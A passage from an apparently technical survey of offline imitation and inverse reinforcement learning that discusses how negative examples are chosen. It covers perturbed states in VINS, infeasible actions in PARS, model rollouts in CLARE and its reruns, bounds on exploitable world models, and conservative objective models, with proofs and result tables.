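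The approximation is better in higher dimensions. On average, only a twenty-fifth of the squared length of the noise lies along a curve in 25 dimensions, compared with a third in three dimensions. The VINS experiments may be closer to the three-dimensional case, since Luo and colleagues perturbed only the robot arm's position in two of the three tasks.

Noise that moves a state along the demonstrated trajectory produces false negatives. If it moves a state with value −5 forward to a point whose true value is −4, the training target at that point is still below −5. The term that fits the recorded states pushes the estimate up toward −4, so the network learns a value somewhere in between.

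### What the theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind, started on a demonstrated state, stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrated set at every step. "Demonstrated" here covers every state the expert could reach, including those that a finite recording happens to miss. The assumptions are:

- The value function already has the right shape, close to the expert's value on the set and falling at slope $\lambda$ outside it. The theorem doesn't show that training on sampled negatives produces this shape.
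- The cloned policy is nearly correct on the set, and the dynamics model is accurate close to it.
- The value function, the policy and the dynamics are smooth, in the sense that a small change of input has a bounded effect. Moving a state slightly must also not move its nearest demonstrated state very far.
- The environment allows small errors to be corrected. From any state within $\varepsilon$ of a demonstrated one, some action close to the expert's shrinks the distance to the set by a factor $c<1$.

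The last assumption matters most. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that falls off a cliff and cannot recover, whatever value function it uses. The search around the cloned action must also be wide enough to include the correcting action.

The proof itself is short. Suppose the robot is at distance $\varepsilon$. The correcting action would bring it to within $c\varepsilon$. The policy may choose a different action, but only if the predicted next state has at least as high a value. A state further from the path loses $\lambda$ per unit of distance. It can only make up for this by lying beside a better stretch of the path, or through errors in the model and the value function. Let $\kappa$ be the most that these can contribute. The new distance $d'$ then satisfies $\lambda d'\le\lambda c\varepsilon+\kappa$, which keeps $d'$ below $\varepsilon$ whenever

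$$\lambda\ge\frac{\kappa}{(1-c)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\kappa=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda$ must be at least 4 if each correction halves the distance, and at least 20 if each removes only a tenth of it.

Making the slope steeper does not always work, because it also magnifies the effect of prediction errors. If the model misplaces the next state by $\delta$, the predicted value can be off by about $\lambda\delta$, so $\kappa$ grows with $\lambda$ too. This error can affect both the chosen and the correcting action, so no slope is sufficient unless $\delta$ is less than half the distance that a correction recovers, which is 0.025 in the first example and 0.005 in the second.

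The theorem also guarantees that if every expert step makes at least a fixed amount of progress, the policy gets close to a state with nearly the goal's value. With a reward of −1 per step, this takes at most about twice as many steps as the expert needs.

### The experiments

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on simulated robot arms, using successful trajectories from a trained policy as demonstrations. The Reach task was too easy to separate the methods, since with ten demonstrations VINS succeeded 99.3% of the time and cloning 98.6%. The table below gives success rates for the other two tasks, Pick-and-Place and Push, with 100 and 200 demonstrations. Each figure averages 10 random seeds, and the main comparison with cloning used 2,000 trials to estimate success. A random policy succeeds about 5% of the time.

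| Success rate (%) | Pick, 100 | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negatives | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| VINS without the cloned action | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| VINS with true dynamics | 76.3 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 63.8 |
| VINS with true dynamics, without the cloned action | 51.4 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

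In the third row, VINS without negatives does worse than the cloned policy it starts from, by 18 points on Pick with 100 demonstrations. So searching for high values is harmful when values outside the demonstration data haven't been corrected, even though the search stays close to the cloned action.

The advantage over cloning is smaller and shrinks with more data, from 8.9 to 2.0 points on Pick and from 6.7 to 3.9 on Push. The comparison is also imperfect because the two methods used different inputs. VINS used a reduced state with coordinates that Luo and colleagues selected by hand, while cloning used the full state because it did worse on the reduced one.

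### Penalising unseen states or unseen actions

Luo and colleagues deliberately penalise states rather than actions. They argue that a policy that has strayed from the demonstrations can return only by taking actions the expert never took, so lowering the value of unseen actions would discourage recovery. They do not expect a Q-function with the same kind of penalty to help.

CQL does penalise unseen actions, but only in recorded states, so its conflict with the other approach is a little narrower than it seems. Suppose an expert always drives straight along the middle of a lane. A car ten centimetres too far left has to steer right. CQL lowers the value of steering right only in the middle of the lane, where it is a mistake. But a network gives similar values to similar states, so it will probably also prefer to go straight when the car is ten centimetres off centre. The objection therefore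 applies to CQL through generalisation, even though its loss is never computed at the off-centre state.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) perturbs recorded states with Gaussian noise, as VINS does, but doesn't use them as negatives. It trains the policy to move from the perturbed state to the next recorded state, with more weight on transitions that lead to higher values. In the recorded states, the same training term keeps the policy to recorded actions. In the paper's plots for a simulated runner, CQL's policy drifts into unfamiliar states of very low value despite its penalty on actions, while the paper's own policy stays almost entirely within the data. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) also reports better results from lowering the values of unseen states than from handling unseen actions alone.

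There is also a theoretical case for allowing actions outside the data. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent take any action that leads to a recorded state. They prove that in a deterministic environment the resulting policy is never worse than one limited to recorded state-action pairs. In their maze example, the four recorded trajectories cover 57 states. The agent limited to recorded pairs reaches the goal from 11 of these states, while the one limited only to recorded states reaches it from all 57.

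In the maze, it is easy to tell whether one state can reach another because the adjacent cells are known. In the continuous tasks, Hepburn and colleagues had to estimate reachability from learned dynamics models. I think this difference is central to the dispute, because penalising only states requires knowing where an unseen action leads. Without that knowledge, the remaining option is to penalise actions.

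The VINS results suggest some caution about unfamiliar actions, since the unseen actions that helped were small corrections to familiar ones. When the search was no longer centred on the cloned action, success on Pick with 100 demonstrations fell from 75.7% to 28.5%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model is inaccurate for unfamiliar actions, but success still fell by 25 points when they made the same change with the true dynamics.

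The objection to penalising actions is weaker for a reward than for a Q-value, because a planner weighs the penalty against later rewards. Under the decay rule of Azad and colleagues, with $\sigma=0.3$ and a reward of 1 on the path, an agent displaced by 0.1 that repeats the expert's action gets 0.33. If it corrects itself with an action that differs from the expert's by 0.1, the combined distance is 0.14 and the reward is 0.21. Correcting lowers the reward by 0.12 once, but afterwards the agent gets 1 per step instead of 0.33. A Q-value already includes future rewards, so the same penalty on a Q-value would rank the correction lower, and no later reward would offset it.

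The planner still needs transitions in which the correction leads back to the expert's path. Azad and colleagues supply them by adding the perturbed pairs to the data for offline reinforcement learning, with the lowered reward but the original next state. This assumes that every small deviation returns to the expert's path within one step. The assumption is a stronger version of the correctability assumption in the VINS theorem, and it is false wherever a small mistake has lasting consequences.

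### Actions that the agent cannot take

Perturbed actions may be good. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) avoids this problem by penalising only physically impossible actions. The method, PARS, lowers these actions' Q-values in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards.

An unseen action can lie inside or outside the convex hull of the actions recorded in a state, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the data contain −0.4 and 0.5, then 0.1 is inside the hull and 0.8 is outside. The network interpolates between known values inside the hull, but networks built from the common ReLU units tend to continue in a straight line outside it, so a Q-value rising at the edge of the data keeps rising.

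Measurements on one dataset for the simulated hopper support this. The recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest learned Q-values averaged 95%. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and bounds the network's predictions, only reduced the 95% to 94%.

PARS samples actions far outside the range the agent can perform and trains their Q-values towards the lowest return the task allows. For a motor limited to ±1, the samples lie between 100 and 200 in either direction, or between 1,000 and 2,000 on the maze tasks. These samples cannot be false negatives because the agent can't perform them, so labelling them requires no guess about what the expert would have done.

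These negatives can still distort the values of usable actions through shared network weights, so PARS leaves a wide gap between them and the motor's limits. Suppose the Q-value is 10 at the edge of the data, at 0.5, and the penalty sets it to 0 at 100. A straight line between these points gives 9.95 at the motor's limit of 1, so the penalty makes the Q-values slope downwards but hardly changes those of usable actions. Performance suffered when the sampled actions were close to the limits. The penalty's weight also mattered on one maze dataset, where scores stayed near 92 for weights from 0.001 to 0.1 but fell to 40.5 at a weight of 1.

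On eight datasets in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, PARS averaged 81.6, compared with 60.6 for the best standard offline method in the comparison and 75.3 for the best method designed for reaching goals. The penalty doesn't account for all of this gain, since PARS also multiplies the rewards by up to 10,000, which together with layer normalisation helps the network distinguish recorded actions from distant ones. The penalty alone helped, but less at large reward scales, and it added almost nothing to a method that never evaluates unseen actions during training.

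If the reward were learned, there would be no observed rewards from which to compute a lowest return, so the target could only be set relative to the rewards on the demonstrations. The penalty would also not apply to errors at feasible states, such as state 5 in the chain, which the agent can enter by an ordinary move.

### Noise scale, and why pixel noise fails

Every perturbation method except the infeasible one depends heavily on the size of the noise. Too little noise leaves most of the surrounding space without negatives, and too much puts negatives on good states. For example, if the expert's path makes a hairpin turn with legs 0.2 apart, noise can move a state of value −5 onto the other leg, where the true value is −2 but the target with $\lambda=2$ is −5.4. The length of the noise also grows with the number of coordinates. A standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate moves a state by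 about 0.17 in 3 dimensions and by about 1 in 100 dimensions.

No single noise level has worked across tasks. Azad and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1.0 for simulated walking and running, 0.1 for a robot hand and 0.03 for the manipulation tasks. They trained policies over a grid of settings and compared their returns, which again requires a simulator.

Luo and colleagues scaled the noise in each coordinate to that coordinate's variance in the demonstrations, and picked by hand which parts of the robot to perturb. Scaling by variance handles differences in units, but it produces the fewest negatives in the directions the demonstrations cover least. For example, if the expert always drives in the exact middle of the lane, the sideways position has no variance, so the sampler never produces an off-centre car.

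Images are harder still to perturb, and Luo and colleagues warn that Gaussian noise may not make sense for pixels. Adding it to a camera image of a robot arm makes the picture grainy but leaves the arm in the same place, so the state is unchanged and the image is a false negative. An arm that is one centimetre off the path produces a clean image in which a few pixels change together. A network can satisfy the loss by giving grainy images low scores, which doesn't teach it how to score clean images of unfamiliar scenes.

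Luo and colleagues suggest perturbing a learned representation instead, where nearby points might correspond to nearby states. Azad and colleagues measure distance partly in learned features, but they add noise to the raw state before encoding it, and none of their experiments used images.

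## Negatives from rollouts in a learned dynamics model

Adding random noise to a state can produce one that the agent could never reach. Running the current policy in a learned dynamics model gives more relevant negatives, because the model predicts that the policy's actions lead to those states. If the policy is good at collecting the current reward, its rollouts move toward the states that the reward function scores too highly, which are the ones that most need a lower score.

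CLARE, the method of Yue and colleagues, gets its negatives from rollouts in a learned dynamics model. It also uses an estimate of the model's accuracy to weight each recorded state-action pair, including the expert's.

### How CLARE trains

Yue and colleagues first fit seven neural networks to all the recorded transitions, both expert and diverse. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. They keep the five networks that best predict held-out transitions and pick one at random for each step of a rollout. A policy therefore gains little from an error that only one network makes, though it can still exploit errors that all five share.

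Training then alternates between the policy and the reward. In the policy phase, CLARE draws batches of 5,000 recorded states, runs the current policy for five steps from each inside the model, and scores the steps with the current reward. It improves the policy on these steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. After 10,000 gradient steps on the policy, CLARE takes five gradient steps on the reward. Five to ten rounds are usually enough and take about an hour on one machine.

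The reward phase uses rollouts from all rounds so far, including those of earlier policies, as negatives. Yue and colleagues keep the old rollouts for stability. The old rollouts probably also keep a corrected error from returning once the policy no longer visits it.

The theory below treats the negatives as the policy's discounted visits from the task's starting states, but in practice they come from five-step rollouts that branch from recorded states. Short rollouts limit how much the model's errors build up, but they also keep every negative within four predicted steps of the data. A fifth of the negatives pair a recorded state with the policy's own action, as in CQL.

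### The reward loss

Let $\hat\rho^\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure inside the model, and let $\tilde\rho^E$ and $\tilde\rho^D$ be the frequencies of state-action pairs in the expert data and in the whole dataset. The loss has four terms:

$$L(r)=Z_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^D}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r).$$

The first term lowers the reward on rollouts, and the second raises it on expert data. The third adjusts the reward on each recorded state-action pair by a weight $\beta(s,a)$, which can be positive or negative. The last term is the regulariser, here the squared reward averaged over the data and the rollouts together. The factor $Z_\beta=1+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^D}[\beta]$ balances the rollout term against the expert and recorded-data terms.

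If every $\beta$ is zero, then $Z_\beta=1$ and the loss is the reward part of the ordinary maximum-entropy objective, with visits in the model replacing visits in the environment. So the penalty on rollouts is the standard method's penalty on the policy's own visits, and CLARE adds the third term.

The weights change what the learned policy imitates. In the plain method, the policy's visits end up as close as possible to the expert's. Yue and colleagues prove that with the weights, and apart from the entropy bonus, its visits in the model end up as close as possible to

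$$\frac{\tilde\rho^E(s,a)+\beta(s,a)\,\tilde\rho^D(s,a)}{Z_\beta}.$$

A positive weight on a diverse pair makes the policy seek out that pair, even though the expert may never have done it. If an expert pair has a negative weight, the policy imitates it less, and at $\beta=-\tilde\rho^E/\tilde\rho^D$ the demonstration has no effect. Lower weights would make the target negative, so the theorem excludes them.

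### From a bound on the return to the weights

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues bound how much worse a policy can do than the expert. They assume true rewards between −1 and 1 and take the return $J$ as an average per step, so the gap is at most 2. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For any policy $\pi$,

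$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(T,\hat T)\big]+2D_{TV}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E)+2D_{TV}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E),$$

where $\hat T$ is the learned model and $T$ the real transition function.

The proof goes from the policy's real visits to the expert's real visits in three steps, with one term for each:

- The same policy visits different states in the model and in reality. Each wrong prediction shifts the distribution of later states, and these shifts add up over the horizon, hence the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Only errors on pairs that the policy visits inside the model count.
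- The policy's visits in the model differ from the recorded expert's visits.
- The recordings are a finite sample, so they differ from what the expert does on average. No choice of policy or weights changes this term.

The bound is loose for long horizons. At CLARE's discount factor of 0.99, the first coefficient is 198, so an average model error of 0.01 contributes 1.98 to a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 2. The learned reward also doesn't appear in the bound. The bound applies to whichever policy we evaluate in the model, and gives no guarantee about a planner that later optimises the same reward.

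The best weights balance the first two terms. Let $c(s,a)$ be the model error at a pair multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a small share of visits from a pair with a large $c$ to the pair with the smallest lowers the first term by the difference in $c$ for each unit of visits moved. It also raises the second term by 2 per unit, because one pair now has too few visits and the other too many. The move therefore reduces their sum only if the difference exceeds 2. The ideal distribution drops every expert pair whose $c$ is more than 2 above the minimum, moves those visits to the pairs that the model predicts best, and matches the expert everywhere else. The optimal $\beta$ makes this distribution the target.

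At a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 2 in $c$ corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in model error, which is a strict standard for keeping a demonstration. The standard also can't be applied directly, because the true error is unknown. In a deterministic simulator, the real next state is a single point, so its total variation distance from any Gaussian prediction is 1. Every pair then has the same error, and the standard can't distinguish between them.

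CLARE's practical version replaces $c$ with the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state, and replaces the comparison with a threshold $u$ that the user sets. Let $N$ be the number of recorded pairs, $N_E$ the number from the expert, $N'$ the number of pairs below the threshold, and $N''$ the number of expert pairs above it. Then

$$\beta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{N''N}{N'N_E} & \text{if the spread is at most } u,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{N}{N_E} & \text{for expert pairs above } u,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{for diverse pairs above } u.\end{cases}$$

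Suppose there are 5,000 expert and 5,000 diverse pairs, and 4,000 of each are below the threshold. The first line gives $1{,}000\times10{,}000/(8{,}000\times5{,}000)=0.25$, and the second gives −2. The weights average to zero, so $Z_\beta=1$.

| Recorded pairs | Number | $\beta$ | Share of upward push without weights | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, model certain | 4,000 | 0.25 | 80% | 90% |
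| Expert, model uncertain | 1,000 | −2 | 20% | 0% |
| Diverse, model certain | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| Diverse, model uncertain | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The uncertain expert pairs lose their whole share of the push, because their weight of −2 cancels what they get from the second term of the loss. CLARE spreads that share evenly over the 8,000 certain pairs, half of which are diverse. A certain expert pair still gets nine times the push of a certain diverse one. If no expert pair were above the uncertainty threshold, every weight would be zero and the diverse data would get no push.

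The threshold affects only recorded pairs, so training pushes down the reward on rollouts equally strongly whether or not the dynamics model's predictions are reliable there.

### Whether to discard demonstrations

The argument for dropping uncertain demonstrations is that the policy plans inside the model. If the model wrongly predicts what follows a demonstrated action, the policy may copy that action for benefits that don't exist.

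But only the model's prediction is in doubt, and the demonstration is still good evidence that the expert chose that action. Once the demonstration no longer raises the pair's reward, any rollout that passes through the pair lowers it, and an expert action becomes a false negative. This is likely to affect rare and difficult moments, such as an emergency stop in driving, where the model has seen few examples and the demonstrations are hardest to replace.

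The five-state chain shows when this matters. The expert spends 10% of discounted visits in state 1, 9% in state 2 and 81% in state 3. If the model is uncertain about state 2, the target drops that 9%. But the agent can't reach state 3 without passing through state 2, so the closest behaviour available is still the expert's. (The derivation of the ideal distribution ignores this constraint because it searches over all distributions, including ones that no policy can produce.) If the model is uncertain about state 3 instead, the target moves the 81% to states 1 and 2, and a policy that matches it walks back and forth without settling at the goal.

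Predicted spread is also a questionable measure of uncertainty. It is high wherever the next state is inherently random, even if many recordings cover that region, and it can be low where all the networks make the same wrong prediction. Disagreement between the networks would be a more direct sign of missing data.

CLARE's policy phase includes a partial safeguard, an extra term with weight 0.25 that raises the probability of recorded actions. This term is behavioural cloning, which needs no dynamics model, so it can preserve an expert's action even when the reward no longer supports it. Yue and colleagues added it to speed up training and acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. Because of this term, CLARE's scores depend on behavioural cloning as well as the reward.

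Discarding demonstrations is easier to defend when the goal is to train a policy in this particular dynamics model. It seems unwise if the reward will be reused elsewhere, because a planner using it with a more accurate dynamics model would still avoid places where the expert chose to go.

### Results on simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with data from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each run used only 10,000 state-action pairs, either all from the expert or half from the expert and half from a medium-quality or random policy. The table gives average returns over seven random seeds. IQ-Learn fits a single Q-function that implies both a policy and a reward, without a dynamics model. The last column shows a naive baseline that uses COMBO, the conservative method for known rewards, in the inner loop of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement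 learning. The "data" column shows the return of the expert, medium or random recordings themselves.

| Recordings | Robot | Data | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | COMBO in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 1.9 | 2873.8 | 17.8 | 256.9 | −525.4 |
| | Hopper | 18.4 | 1891.5 | 110.2 | 523.6 | 0.7 |
| | Ant | −64.4 | 1960.0 | −427.6 | −247.2 | 113.8 |
| | Half-Cheetah | −505.1 | 1113.7 | −86.7 | 123.9 | −11.0 |
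| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3496.3 | 3613.4 | 1674.2 | 1676.8 | 19.6 |
| | Hopper | 1422.7 | 2135.0 | 947.0 | 2049.8 | 27.6 |
| | Ant | 3969.0 | 3879.4 | 2146.0 | 222.2 | −33.2 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 4667.8 | 4888.6 | 2375.0 | 2957.7 | −0.2 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5010.4 | 4990.5 | 1665.7 | 2445.4 | 23.2 |
| | Hopper | 3603.2 | 2604.5 | 1436.1 | 2854.4 | 34.5 |
| | Ant | 5172.8 | 3940.3 | 1797.9 | 375.4 | 48.1 |
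| | Half-Cheetah | 10748.7 | 4975.1 | 242.4 | 3750.5 | −0.4 |

CLARE had the best average in eleven of the twelve rows and lost to IQ-Learn on expert-only Hopper. It matched the expert on Walker2d but reached less than half of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah. More demonstrations closed that gap, and its return was 10,930 with 50,000 expert pairs and 50,000 medium ones.

Some of the margins are partly due to weak baselines. Behavior cloning scored 17.8 on the Walker2d mixture but 1665.7 on expert data alone, probably because it also imitated the random half of the mixture. CLARE's training separates the expert's state-action pairs from the rest, so a fairer comparison would have trained the clone on only the expert's pairs.

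The COMBO baseline did worse than cloning in ten of the twelve rows. A conservative policy learner may visit fewer overrated states, which would deprive the reward network of the most useful negatives. But Offline ML-IRL, by Zeng and colleagues, also uses a conservative learner inside inverse reinforcement learning, and it scored 11,231 on Half-Cheetah, though with many more recorded transitions. The baseline's failure is therefore better evidence about this implementation on small datasets than about using a conservative learner in general.

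In a separate comparison, adding 5,000 random pairs to 5,000 expert pairs changed CLARE's return by 4% or less on three robots and lowered it from 1,714 to 1,114 on Half-Cheetah. Adding 5,000 medium pairs instead raised the return on all four robots, at least roughly doubling it on Half-Cheetah and Ant. Diverse data therefore seem to need some good behaviour to be useful. With medium data, CLARE's return was within 5% of the medium policy's on every robot except Hopper. CLARE may therefore partly imitate the medium policy, although on Half-Cheetah it scored about the same from expert data alone.

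CLARE's performance depends a good deal on the threshold $u$. After rescaling the uncertainty to between 0 and 1, Yue and colleagues report that performance improves as $u$ falls and CLARE discards more. Since a threshold of 1 discards nothing and gives plain maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in the model, this trend supports the weights. The trend is less consistent in their detailed table. Among thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the middle value was best in nine of twelve settings and 0.4 in the other three. On Walker2d with random data, the return was 2,990 at 0.6 but 1,083 at 0.8, and on Half-Cheetah with random data it was 1,119 at 0.6 but 453 at 0.4. Like Azad and colleagues, they picked the best value for each setting by its score in the simulator.

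The CLARE paper also tested the learned reward on its own by training a new SAC agent in the real simulator with that reward in place of the true one. The agent performed well, and its training was steadier than with the true reward. This is the most direct evidence for CLARE's reward, because the test uses neither the dynamics model nor the cloning term, and the agent is free to find any state that the reward overrates.

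### Reruns by other researchers

Zeng and colleagues ran CLARE's official code with whole expert trajectories and far larger diverse datasets. The medium dataset alone has a million transitions. The table gives average returns over six seeds with 5,000 expert pairs. The replay dataset contains everything a policy did during training.

| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,512 | 12,175 | 5,384 |
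| Cloning the expert | 2,801 | 4,472 | 2,329 |
| CLARE, medium data | 3,015 | 841 | 237 |
| CLARE, replay data | 2,888 | 437 | 292 |
| CLARE, medium and expert data | 3,350 | 623 | 960 |

CLARE did well on Hopper but fell far below cloning on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Cloning was also much stronger here than in the original paper. With 10,000 expert pairs on Half-Cheetah, it scored 4,936, while Yue and colleagues reported 242. The new score is almost equal to CLARE's published 4,975, though cloning's results varied widely between seeds. On Walker2d, CLARE's published return is still well above the new cloning result.

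Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor results to the target distribution. They argue that when demonstrations are few and most of the data are poor, matching all the data forces the policy to copy the poor behaviour. But the formula for the weights limits this effect. In the example above, increasing the diverse data from 5,000 pairs to a million raises their share of the upward push from 10% to 20%. The share can't exceed 20% because only 20% of the demonstrations were above the threshold. The explanation therefore holds only if the model is uncertain about most of the expert's behaviour.

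That may well have happened in the rerun, because its dynamics models learned only from the diverse dataset, whereas CLARE's original procedure also trains them on the demonstrations. A model trained only on medium-quality running is likely to make uncertain predictions about expert running. If so, CLARE should do better when the diverse data also include expert recordings. With 10,000 demonstrations, its return did rise, from 841 to 2,021 on Half-Cheetah and from 825 to 3,246 on Walker2d. With 5,000, it clearly rose only on Walker2d. Two of CLARE's Half-Cheetah results are identical in the tables for 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, down to the standard deviation, so they probably come from the same runs.

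Shao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation*, reran CLARE with five expert trajectories and three seeds. They used implicit Q-learning instead of CLARE's own policy learner, so their results don't test the original method. On a scale where the expert scores 100, CLARE beat cloning on Half-Cheetah with medium data, 32 to 13, and lost on Walker2d, 50 to 99. In six maze tasks, CLARE scored between −3 and 46, while cloning scored between 16 and 100.

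Shao and colleagues attribute the maze results to the agent having to act in many places where the expert never went. Starting rollouts near the data and lowering the reward on unfamiliar states keeps the policy close to the demonstrations, but gives it few examples of how to return from further away. They instead train a reverse model, which predicts the previous state. They run it backwards from expert states to produce trajectories that end on the expert's path, and reward only the expert's own state-action pairs. Their method scored between 113 and 155 in the mazes. Model-generated data can therefore be more useful as routes back to the demonstrations than as negatives, at least where the agent often starts far from them.

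In both reruns, CLARE does decently on Hopper and poorly on Walker2d, the task where its original result was most striking. The datasets, policy learner and model training all differ from the original, so the reruns don't refute the published numbers, but they suggest that the method is sensitive to its setup.

### When the model is wrong

Errors in the learned model can produce negatives that could never occur in the real environment. In a maze example from *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a rollout passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps, where a realistic path takes seven. Suppose the expert took the seven-step path, the expert and the policy both stay at the goal once they arrive, and the discount factor is 0.9. The goal then accounts for $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the expert's discounted visits and $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the policy's discounted visits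 in the model. Because the policy's share is larger, the reward update lowers the reward at the goal. It also raises the reward of squares along the expert's detour.

Training continues in this direction until the planner chooses the longer route in the model, which requires a reward for the detour. The learned reward then includes a correction for the model's error. The real maze has no shortcut to discourage, and the extra reward may lead an agent to linger on the way.

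*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern in a five-by-five grid, where the expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. One method fitted a dynamics model to 100 expert trajectories, froze it, and then learned a reward. Its rollouts often made diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, and it gave high rewards to squares far from the goal. It put 11% of the total on a square three steps below the goal, on a scale where the true reward puts 100% on the goal. A method that learned the reward and the dynamics together, with a strong requirement to predict the data accurately, made fewer illegal moves and kept high rewards close to the goal. When that requirement was weak, the illegal moves tended to point towards the goal. A high reward and a model that makes the reward too easy to reach can explain the same expert behaviour,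 so that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The model can also miss negatives that should occur. In the five-state chain, state 5 has a reward of 2, which is too high, and the expert never moves right from state 3, so a model trained on the expert's recordings has no data on that move. If the model predicts a move to state 4, rollouts reach state 5 and training lowers the reward there, but if it predicts a wall, rollouts never reach state 5 and the reward stays at 2. Predicting a wall also gives moving right from state 3 the same result as staying, so if the reward depends only on the state, a maximum-entropy policy picks the two actions equally often. In the real chain, that policy leaves state 3.

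A few recordings of moving right from state 3 would show where that move leads, even if they came from a poor policy. Random data can therefore help, but only if it includes the moves the planner would choose.

### How much model error a planner can tolerate

Even a good model can mislead a planner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

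The argument concerns how returns change when we adjust a policy slightly. If the real and predicted returns always increase in the same direction, they must rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other, so they rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders. The same argument applies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain small variations.

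Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also limits their size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation error of the model over all state-action pairs. Rearranging the paper's result, no two policies can be in the wrong order by more than

$$\frac{n(n-1)\,\delta}{1+(n-1)\,\delta}$$

in both the model and the environment. With $\delta=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is 50 out of 100. The limit is tight, so some environments come this close to it, though a typical model may do much better. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

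In offline learning, $\delta$ is hard to limit because it includes pairs outside the data, where the recordings don't constrain the error. If that error can be as large as 1, the formula allows a reversal of 99 out of 100. The bound of Yue and colleagues is less demanding because it includes model error only on pairs that the policy visits in the model. This is a reason to keep the policy near the data, which CLARE does with short rollouts and a reward that is low elsewhere. The drawback is that its negatives also stay near the data.

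The alternative is to improve the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show a judge pairs of model rollouts, ask which is more physically realistic, and adjust the model to make that rollout more likely. They ask about realism because a judge asked which rollout does the task better might pick one that passes through a wall. Their method chooses rollouts that start where the model is most uncertain, since exploitation in practice concentrates there. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from uniformly chosen starts raised it to 93.2%.

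A program that knew the true dynamics judged the comparisons in these experiments, so human judgements may be less reliable. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn a model from scratch, since about a million of them gave accuracy comparable to 1,000 recorded transitions. They are better suited to correcting specific errors, such as a wall that the model wrongly treats as open, which would otherwise turn visits to the goal into negatives.

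## Negatives found by optimising against the current reward

Rollouts in a dynamics model find an overrated state only if the model predicts that the policy can reach it. A direct search can also look for overrated states by changing an input to the reward network to raise its reward, then using the result as a negative. Training lowers the reward for that input, and the search starts again on the updated network.

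Searching for negatives by optimising against the current reward needs no dynamics model, so prediction errors cannot affect it. But the search does not account for how the agent moves, so it may return states that no policy could reach. The main methods of this kind solve related problems rather than offline inverse reinforcement learning. One learns from designs with measured scores, one learns a policy, and one learns a reward from people's preferences.

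### Gradient ascent on the input

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses design problems, in which a designer has a fixed list of past designs $x$ with measured scores $y$, such as protein sequences and their fluorescence, and wants a new design with a higher score. The usual approach fits a network $f(x)$ to the scores and then adjusts $x$ to raise $f(x)$. In a high-dimensional space, this tends to produce an invalid design that the network overrates, much as a planner reaches an overrated state.

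Conservative objective models (COMs) look for such designs during training. From each recorded design in a batch, the method takes 50 steps of gradient ascent, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\nabla_x f(x)$, and uses the endpoint as a negative. Let $D$ be the recorded designs and $\mu$ the distribution of endpoints. The loss is

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[f(x)]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

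This is the CQL loss with measured scores in place of Bellman targets. Both halves of the penalty seem to matter. In *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Sotirov, Paine and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with a quantum circuit. They tried each half alone on a small test function and concluded that the method needs both.

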